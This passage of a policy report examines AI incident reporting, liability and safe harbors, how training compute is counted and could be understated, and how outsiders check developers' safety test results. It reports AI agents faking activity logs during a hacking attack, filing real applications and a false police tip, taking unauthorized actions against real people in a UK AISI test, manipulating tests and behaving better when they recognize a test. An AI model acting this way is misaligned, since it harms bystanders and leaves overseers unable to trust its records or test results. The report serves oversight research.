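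A root-cause analysis of the visa applications, for example, would explain why the practice form failed to load, why the test environment could reach the live website and why nothing stopped the model after its first application in May, as well as the model's decision to use the real form. Each explanation suggests a different fix, and an official who received the analysis could warn other developers with similar test environments.

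Tamper-resistant logs matter because the agents under investigation may be able to alter ordinary ones. OpenAI's models faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack. A log on a separate system that the agents cannot write to would be much better evidence.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend restricting agents to an approved list of network destinations where possible, and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. These measures could have helped detect the January break-in sooner, because the test was supposed to have no outside connections and any would have been suspicious. They would have helped less in Philadelphia, where the model was supposed to visit real websites and only reading what it wrote in the form would have revealed the problem. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that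 its monitoring can catch such behavior.

Because the guidance is voluntary, a company may keep poor logs or delete them. GovAI proposes that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve. That would be useful even if officials rarely asked for the data, because an investigator could still find out months later what happened.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes the guidance for leaving victims exposed. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders' reports. But the Philadelphia police could not have used such a channel, because they had no reason to suspect that an AI had written the tip. Such victims depend on the developer to find the incident and tell the right person. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for timely notice to "the right sets of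 actors" in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI did not give such notice when it emailed a public inbox in Australia.

### Candor and liability

A good incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The company therefore has a reason to report late and vaguely, or not at all.

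Legal protection for companies that report, usually called a safe harbor, reduces this problem by lowering the cost of reporting. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $30 million in regulatory fines and $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer conceals the incident, there is a 20 percent chance that the government finds out, and the developer then loses the same $50 million and pays a penalty for concealment.

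| Fines for companies that report | Cost of reporting | Penalty for concealment needed to make reporting as cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Charged in full | $50 million | $200 million |
| Waived | $20 million | $50 million |

The waiver makes a reporting duty much easier to enforce, but it does not replace a penalty for concealment. Without one, hiding the incident costs an expected $10 million, still less than the $20 million cost of reporting it. The federal approach in late 2026 resembles this case. The task force has reportedly encouraged agencies to waive fines, but nobody has said what happens to a company that doesn't report an incident.

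The main argument against leniency is that it weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this in their model by charging those who confess as much as they could have expected to pay if they had kept quiet. If agencies charge nothing, a careless developer that reports promptly pays less for its carelessness than before. The administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety in October, according to *Trump AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), but a month later it was reportedly asking agencies to limit that liability.

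Leniency may also offer companies less than it appears. Fischer and Presta observe that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone. The main federal computer-crime statute requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted on its own. Federal agencies cannot waive a state's claims or a victim's private lawsuit, and California has already sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. A developer's lawyers might reasonably advise against giving the federal government a frank report that could later become evidence in a California court. Congress would probably have to limit how other courts and agencies may use the reports before lawyers changed that advice.

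American aviation has a narrower form of leniency. Voluntary reports go to NASA, which removes the identity of the person who reported, rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, but offers no protection for crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*.

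Some of this would transfer to AI. Leniency for near misses and honest mistakes, but not for serious harm or deliberate violations, would encourage candor without excusing the worst conduct. If the ten-day limit started with the event, Anthropic would have lost its protection on July 28, two months before it knew about the Philadelphia tip. If it started with discovery, a company could keep its protection by checking its logs less often. Lawmakers could start the limit at discovery but require companies to review their logs at fixed intervals. Anonymity would be much harder, since there are only a few frontier developers and the details of an incident would often identify the company.

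GovAI recommends testing safe harbors in pilot programs while requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. It would also have developers plan repairs and officials check that they carry them out. Combining these measures is sensible because the government then gets an investigation and a repair in exchange for leniency, rather than only a report. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. A company that stopped reporting would lose money without the government having to prove a violation in court, but a company that expected to have something to hide could decline to join.

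### Putting the duty into law

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

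Under this timetable, a report on the Philadelphia tip would have been due on October 5. If the bill had covered the Australian breach, OpenAI's month-long delay would have missed the deadline by about three weeks. The report on the January break-in would still have come in August. Including dangerous capabilities is valuable because a developer would have to report an alarming test result before any accident occurred. But it also adds to the incentive to test less, which Kolt and colleagues warn about.

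Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. Officials could then correct a bad definition more easily than California can correct its statute, but developers could also use the consultation to argue for narrow coverage. A threshold that covered only the largest models might exclude Claude Haiku 4.5. That may be acceptable for catastrophic risks, but small models can reveal faults in a company's monitoring that also affect its large ones.

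DiMolfetta describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation for firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would cover routine practice instead of accidents. Officials who received only incident reports would not know if a company had handed most of the work of training its next model to AI agents, as long as nothing went wrong. Regular disclosures would also help officials interpret incident reports, since ten control incidents is a far higher rate at a company that ran a thousand agents than at one that ran a million.

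### Who would read the reports

Most of the federal bodies involved in incident reporting can advise developers but cannot order them to do much.

The government's main technical group for frontier models is a center within NIST, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center tests models before release alongside the NSA, under a voluntary arrangement from June 2026, and helped write the October guidance. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company for hiding an incident or make it hand over logs. The White House has assigned NIST to work with industry so that standards and response plans cover AI, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) explain in *AI Incident Management*.

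Much of this work is new, as NIST's plans show. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants. In November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it listed three areas for future work: collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

CISA's greater experience with mandatory incident reports suggests that a new law would take time to produce any. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that companies were still waiting for important details of the rules in September 2026. Moran's bill would also depend on thresholds that an agency has yet to write.

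The NSA can contribute hacking expertise through its Super Intelligence Security Center, and could compare companies' reports with what it knows about foreign attackers. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. Emergent reports that the commission had signaled, before the task force's November advice, that it might sue AI companies over the safety of their products. If the commission reads the incident reports, companies will write them with a lawsuit in mind.

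Other industries have faced this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study, compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. NIST might be able to do what NASA does in aviation, receiving candid accounts and publishing the lessons without names. A separate body would then need the power to investigate serious incidents and order repairs. Michael's channel may not fit either role well, since the Pentagon is a customer of AI companies and has been in a dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models.

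None of these bodies seems to have published how many people it has to read incident reports. A few specialists could handle a dozen serious incidents a year, but reports of near misses from every developer would require a larger staff, including people who could tell a new kind of failure from a familiar one. Even a well-staffed office would have few options if a report were alarming, because the October guidance gives no official the power to stop a training run or make a company keep its agents offline.

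## Counting a training run's compute and checking the count

Most of the reports that the European Union and California require from developers concern models above a compute threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Developers count the operations themselves, so a regulator has to know how much a developer could raise or lower its figure without lying, and whether anyone else could detect a false one.

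### Two ways to count

A developer can calculate a run's compute from the design of the model or from the chips it used.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

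compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares this shortcut with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters go into the formula.

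The calculation from the hardware is also a multiplication:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Suppose 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40 percent utilization for 90 days. They perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations and pass 10^26 after about 29 days.

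Erben and colleagues put typical utilization between 20 and 60 percent. Someone who knew the number of chips and days in this example, but not the utilization, could say only that the run took between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 operations. A company could also miscount by using the wrong peak speed. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a company that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit speed in the formula would report half the true amount.

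For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models accept either method and allow an error of 30 percent of the reported figure. Suppose a run really took 1.05 × 10^25 operations, and a developer's two estimates are 0.85 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25. Both are within the margin, so the developer can report the lower one and stay under the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would make developers report both estimates, so the regulator would at least know that the case was close.

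### What counts as training

Much larger differences come from deciding which work to count. Suppose a developer uses 3.6 × 10^26 operations on a new model and all related work. The table applies the Commission's guidelines and the recommendations in the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* to this imaginary project.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
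|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on a large body of text | 7 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning: updates to the model | 0.5 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning: the model's attempts at tasks | 1.5 | Count, under a general rule | Not addressed |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | Count | Not addressed |
| Training a reward model, which scores the attempts | 1 | Leave out | Not addressed |
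| Training a stronger model to learn from | 20 | Leave out | Not addressed |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | 4 | Leave out | Leave out |
| **Total** | **36** | **11** | **At least 7.5** |

Under the Commission's rules, this model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A developer following the Forum's rules could argue that it took 7.5 × 10^25. Both figures are far above Europe's threshold, but only the first exceeds a threshold of 10^26.

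In reinforcement learning, it matters whether a count includes the model's attempts at tasks, because the model may use far more compute making those attempts than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give an extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from that move took about 10^11. A count of the learning alone would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. The Commission doesn't mention such attempts by name, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

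Synthetic data is material that one model produces to train another. The Commission counts the compute used to produce it, including the compute spent on discarded samples. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model generates ten samples for every one that an equally large model trains on, generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training on it.

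Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could also use, partly because that compute is hard to determine. The Commission leaves it out only when the data is publicly accessible, since a developer may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text. A developer can therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but few are likely to do this just to avoid a report, because their rivals could then use the data too.

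Counting rules differ for merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into a mixture of experts. The Commission would add up the compute for all ten, for a total of 10^26. The Forum would do the same if the developer then trained the combination as a whole. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25, because they think combining models mostly pools existing abilities. They acknowledge that a company could exploit this rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, though they found no evidence that this would become common.

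In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The biggest omission in the table is the compute used to train the teacher, which doesn't count towards the student's total under the Commission's rules. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, describes an early example, DistilBERT. It kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute.

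This rule is defensible because a teacher may have many students, and adding its full compute to each would greatly exaggerate the total. The teacher also usually passes the threshold on its own. But if a developer keeps the teacher for internal use, it may never have to send the AI Office a model report on the teacher, and the student it releases could be below the threshold.

Leading developers also have the most to gain from distillation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* finds that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when the teacher model already exists or will have many students. If a company must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is generally better.

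### Staying under a threshold

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to stop training early. If the run on 100,000 chips ended after 28 days instead of 29, it would use about 9.7 × 10^25 operations and stay under 10^26. The model would be almost as capable as one trained for the full 29 days, but this does little harm, because a regulator who chose such a round number can't have thought that a model just below it was safe.

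A developer could hide more compute by splitting a run into stages. It might use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, release it, use another 9 × 10^25 to improve it, and give the result a new name. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Commission includes compute used for any earlier weights that a new model starts from. The developer could therefore hide the total only by falsely reporting where the second model came from.

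Relabeling is harder to police because the same work can have two purposes. The Commission's count excludes compute used for safety tests and other evaluations. If a company tests a model on a million programming problems and then trains the next version on the correct solutions, it could label the compute as evaluation, even though that compute also produced synthetic training data. The Commission could resolve this by counting any work whose output goes into training, whatever its original purpose. An auditor would still need records that trace the data from one model to the next.

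The Forum's recommendations could also mean fewer reports from developers that do exceed a threshold. If several variants of one model pass it, the Forum would require a report only on the best variant in each period, such as six months. This would save a lot of repetitive work. But a variant that is mediocre overall could be unusually good at cyberattacks, and the developer would decide whether to report it separately.

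### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders have several ways to estimate how much compute a developer could have used, but learning what the developer did with it is much harder.

Chip sales set the broadest limit, since nobody can compute more than the world's chips allow. Chipmakers do not consistently disclose sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives estimates with 90 percent confidence intervals. For Nvidia and AMD, the estimates start from company revenue. Sales figures alone don't show who trains on the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

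Cloud companies know more because they bill developers for the chips. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them for several months has probably done a large training run. Erben and colleagues explain that the cloud company could calculate the maximum size of that run without looking at the model or the data. The estimate would be too high if the customer also used the chips for other work. A developer could avoid detection by dividing a run among several cloud companies. The check is also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google.

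The main obstacle is legal. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing, but regulators may need new powers to obtain it. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the AI Office would also need help from other governments, especially the US government. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer cloud records as proof of compliance.

Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission, just as they can help check greenhouse gas reports. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the cooling equipment makes these sites hard to hide. Analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out how much power the computers use. They then estimate the number of chips from that power use and the types of chip the owner probably had at the time.

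Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. It settled on 147. It expects its estimates of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

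As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The rest includes small sites and sites that outsiders haven't noticed. An undeclared run could take place at any of them, although the largest runs need sites that are hard to miss.

Knowing about a data center is not enough to determine what training happens there. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a data center in Nebraska had the capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2026. If all of that capacity were used for one 90-day run at 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. The same capacity could instead be used for a dozen runs of 10^26 operations each, or for answering users' questions with no training. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative.

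Such an estimate can disprove a claim to have used more compute than the site could supply, but a developer trying to avoid a reporting threshold would want to understate its compute. If it reported 9 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 3 × 10^26, the estimate would not expose the false report, because both figures are well within the Omaha site's capacity. The estimate would be more useful against a small company that said it had no access to a large cluster.

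Electricity records could show how heavily a site was used. The Omaha site has an estimated 237 megawatts of power for its computers. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a week, using about 42 gigawatt-hours. But chips may draw similar amounts of power at different levels of utilization. If utilization could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, the same 42 gigawatt-hours could correspond to between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a range too wide to show whether a run passed 10^26. A utility's meter also cannot separate training from other work, and it does not measure power that the site generates with its own gas turbines.

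Regulators can also use scaling laws to estimate compute roughly from a model's test scores. Erben and colleagues would therefore have them investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could uncover a false report or an unreported run, but it would also flag a company that had found a more efficient training method or distilled a strong teacher model. Regulators should therefore question the company before deciding whether to fine it.

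### Checking records and chips

A regulator with access to a developer's records can check the count more thoroughly by comparing the estimate from the model's design with the one from the hardware and asking for the logs behind both. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, however, some hardware fails about every half hour, and logs for every chip would be hard to handle. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the number of chips, utilization and running time.

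They regard a difference of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates as evidence of noncompliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a twofold mismatch proves little. A developer could also make false figures agree, as with the cross-checks that Belfield suggests. Public information is not much help. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, notes that DeepSeek has not disclosed its widely reported use of Huawei chips for training.

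An inspector could make falsification harder by repeating parts of a run. The developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data it used between them. The inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy at the start of each one, and check that the result matched the copy at the end. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, checking 100 intervals would have an over 99 percent chance of finding at least one false one. If the run had 10,000 intervals, these checks would take about 1 percent of the original compute.

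The inspector would need access to the weights and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Small numerical differences between chips can also prevent an exact match, so the inspector would have to decide how large a difference to accept. The method tests only the run that the developer declared, so it can't detect runs that the developer left out of its records.

Chips that log their own activity could help officials detect undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal in which chips keep these logs, officials regularly inspect them, and governments track who buys the chips. All three are necessary, because otherwise a developer could train on chips that officials did not know about, or report only the logs it wanted them to see.

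This last approach is the furthest from use. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the necessary technology was not yet available and that a comprehensive system would take a worldwide effort by governments, chipmakers and developers. None of the AI reporting laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois relies on such logs. Comparing two estimates requires no new technology, and cloud companies could supply usage records with fairly modest technical work. For now, regulators would learn more by using these two methods than by waiting for chips that can produce such logs.

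### How well compute predicts capability

Even an accurate count is useful only if compute indicates what a model can do. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's article on compute-based policies. More pre-training consistently produced more capable models.

The relationship between training compute and capability has weakened. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. Some of the gain came from having the model generate longer reasoning when it answered, which doesn't count as training. Tools such as web search and programming software can also make a model more capable without further training.

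Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that developers might be running out of good data for larger pre-training runs. Reasoning methods could then, the paper argued, produce better models without crossing the compute thresholds, and more companies could reach the frontier. Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models support part of this argument, since most of them did not exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. But xAI's Grok 4 took about five times that amount, so the most ambitious developers are still using more compute.

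Reasoning training also uses compute, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the amount was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that started at 10 percent of pre-training compute would match it within five months, though no developer could sustain such growth for long. Counts that cover reinforcement learning would capture much of this compute if they included the model's attempts at tasks. A rule that counted only updates to the model would become less informative as reasoning training grew.

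The best argument for compute thresholds is that they are only needed to select models for closer review. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, would use them to trigger notifications and further tests, whose results would inform what safeguards a model needs. A harmless model above the threshold would then cause some unnecessary paperwork, but missing a dangerous model below it would be a more serious mistake. The EU partly guards against this by allowing the Commission to classify such a model on other grounds.

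Compute is still the most practical basis for a notice that has to arrive before training begins, because the alternatives have their own problems. A capability test is more direct, but it can't be run until the model exists, and a developer can train a model to do badly on it. Training costs are known earlier, but companies disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and a fixed amount of money buys more compute each year.

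Choosing the threshold is harder because the right number depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it. A government that wants early warning of new abilities should follow the largest runs, while one that wants to find every model capable of a particular kind of harm needs a lower threshold and much more staff.

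A threshold could also rise as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2026, that threshold would have been about 5 × 10^25 operations. Legislators would not have to guess how fast compute will grow, but every developer's reporting duties would depend on a figure that usually only one company knows.

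## Developers' safety test results and the outsiders who check them

Regulators can use a compute figure to decide which models to look at more closely, but it doesn't show what those models can do. To learn that, officials depend mostly on safety tests, which developers usually design, run and interpret themselves. Even an honest developer makes testing choices that can change the result. Outside evaluators, some of them working inside the companies, have begun to examine those choices.

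### How a developer produces a test result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks by itself. It gives the model 50 hacking tasks, having promised stronger safeguards if the model completes at least half. The developer has to make five decisions before it can report a result.

| Decision | How an honest result can be wrong | How a selective result can look complete |
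|---|---|---|
| Which test to use | The tasks miss the dangerous ability | The developer runs several tests and reports the most reassuring |
| Which version of the model to test | Engineers change the model afterwards | The tested version refuses tasks that an unrestricted one would attempt |
| How hard to try | Testers run out of time | The report covers one attempt per task, though an attacker could make many |
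| How to score | Broken tasks count as failures | Near successes count as failures |
| How to compare the score with the threshold | There are too few tasks for a reliable score | The report gives the verdict without the uncertainty |

Choosing which test to report can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose such a model would score below the danger threshold on 30 percent of reasonable tests. A developer that runs one test has a 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model. If it runs five independent tests and reports only the most reassuring, the chance is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. The developer could still describe the chosen test accurately and in full, just as medical researchers can accurately report a trial whose main outcome they changed after seeing the data.

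Test results depend on which version of a model is tested, because the model changes during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of the final version, shortly before release, come too late for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. Results also depend on whether the tested version has safeguards. A model that refuses most hacking requests might score 5 percent on a hacking test, and the same model without those refusals 45 percent. The lower score is a fair guide to what ordinary users can get from the model, but someone who stole the weights could probably remove the refusals.

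Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing a task on each independent try has a 65 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. Both figures are accurate, but only the second would exceed a threshold set between them. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

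Scoring errors can make a model's score too low or too high. If 10 of 50 tasks are broken and can't be solved, a model that completes 30 of the other 40 scores 60 percent instead of 75. METR noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor, which can raise a model's score even if it lacks the ability the testers want to measure.

If the threshold is 50 percent, a developer whose model scores 42 percent on 50 tasks can truthfully report a score below it. But the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could easily be above the threshold. A regulator would need to know the number of tasks and attempts to judge how weak this evidence is.

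### Models that recognize a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better in tests than elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of realistic situations, detects half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Its tests will show misbehavior 5 percent of the time. If the next version detects 80 percent of its tests but otherwise behaves the same, the figure falls to 2 percent. The developer could then honestly report that misbehavior in its tests had fallen by more than half.

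It helps if the developer also reports how often the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested, but this is only a partial solution because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Records of how models behave in real work inside the company are better evidence, but outsiders can see them only if the company gives them access.

### What developers disclose

Stanford researchers publish an annual index of how much developers disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and compute, so outsiders have little information for checking the compute figures that developers file.

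Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The scores fell into three groups, with averages of about 75, 35 and 15.

Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. Stanford HAI points out that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria. That edition also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31. Adding companies can't have lowered Meta's own score, though tougher criteria may explain some of its fall.

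In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. One plausible reason is that business customers ask for this information before they buy.

The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing a weak test. It also predates California's reporting law, so it can't show whether mandatory reports are better.

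Even two detailed reports may be hard to compare. If two developers each publish a rate of deceptive behavior, the figures may come from tests with almost nothing in common. Anthropic wrote that designing safety tests "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom", as VentureBeat reported. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. Running the same tests on both companies' models makes the results comparable, and a rival has little reason to be generous, but such an exchange depends on competitors agreeing to it.

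### Where outsiders agreed and disagreed with developers

METR has checked several of Anthropic's reports against evidence not available to the public. METR's conclusions range from broad agreement to a finding that Anthropic had not made its case.

In March 2026, METR largely confirmed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy and other internal materials, and METR (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

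Two months later METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, on the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR pointed to weaknesses in a survey and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and the company had answered more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

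The next disagreement was about whether AI had passed the threshold of doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

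Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after July 15. An official who wanted to act on an early warning would have needed the private version in August.

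METR also made its own estimate of a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on tests, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

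| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It was unsure why including other developers' models lowered the estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Good access did not establish how fast the company was moving, but it let officials see how much uncertainty a single number would leave out.

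Outsiders have also tested other companies' models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's staff could examine the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had in-house, and could read the reasoning those models write out before they answer. Most reporting laws barely cover these internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

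All these companies agreed to give METR access. A developer that expects an embarrassing finding can decline, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of reports from developers that don't invite outsiders.

### What the British government's own test added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models itself, so it does not have to rely on developers' results. Anthropic says the US and British government testers it works with have deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Some of that knowledge would be hard for a company to obtain.

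An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested four models and confirmed no cases of sabotage. However, two of the models often refused the tasks, and those refusals don't show what the models would have done if they had accepted.

In July 2026 AISI ran a routine cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 19 instances, with no known harm.

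AISI said it had not anticipated how extensive and severe this behavior would be, according to Cyber Daily. Few organizations outside the companies know these models better, so if the developers' published reports had not prepared AISI for the result, they were unlikely to have prepared less expert officials. AISI also had its own records of the test, which meant no one had to wait for a developer to search its logs and decide what to disclose.

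In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make the misconduct less frequent, although the model often judged the same conduct harmful when AISI asked about it separately. A developer that tested the model's values only by asking it questions could have honestly reported a reassuring result.

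Newer Claude models misbehaved less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some or all of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests. An official who read only that misbehavior had fallen would have missed this possibility.

Anthropic published its own account the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's finding thus led to another self-report, which the government could check against its own records.

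AISI made mistakes of its own. It misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which it said pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. It also didn't tell the models to leave real people alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. The test therefore doesn't show how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use. No one can calculate a rate from 19 instances without knowing how many runs there were, either.

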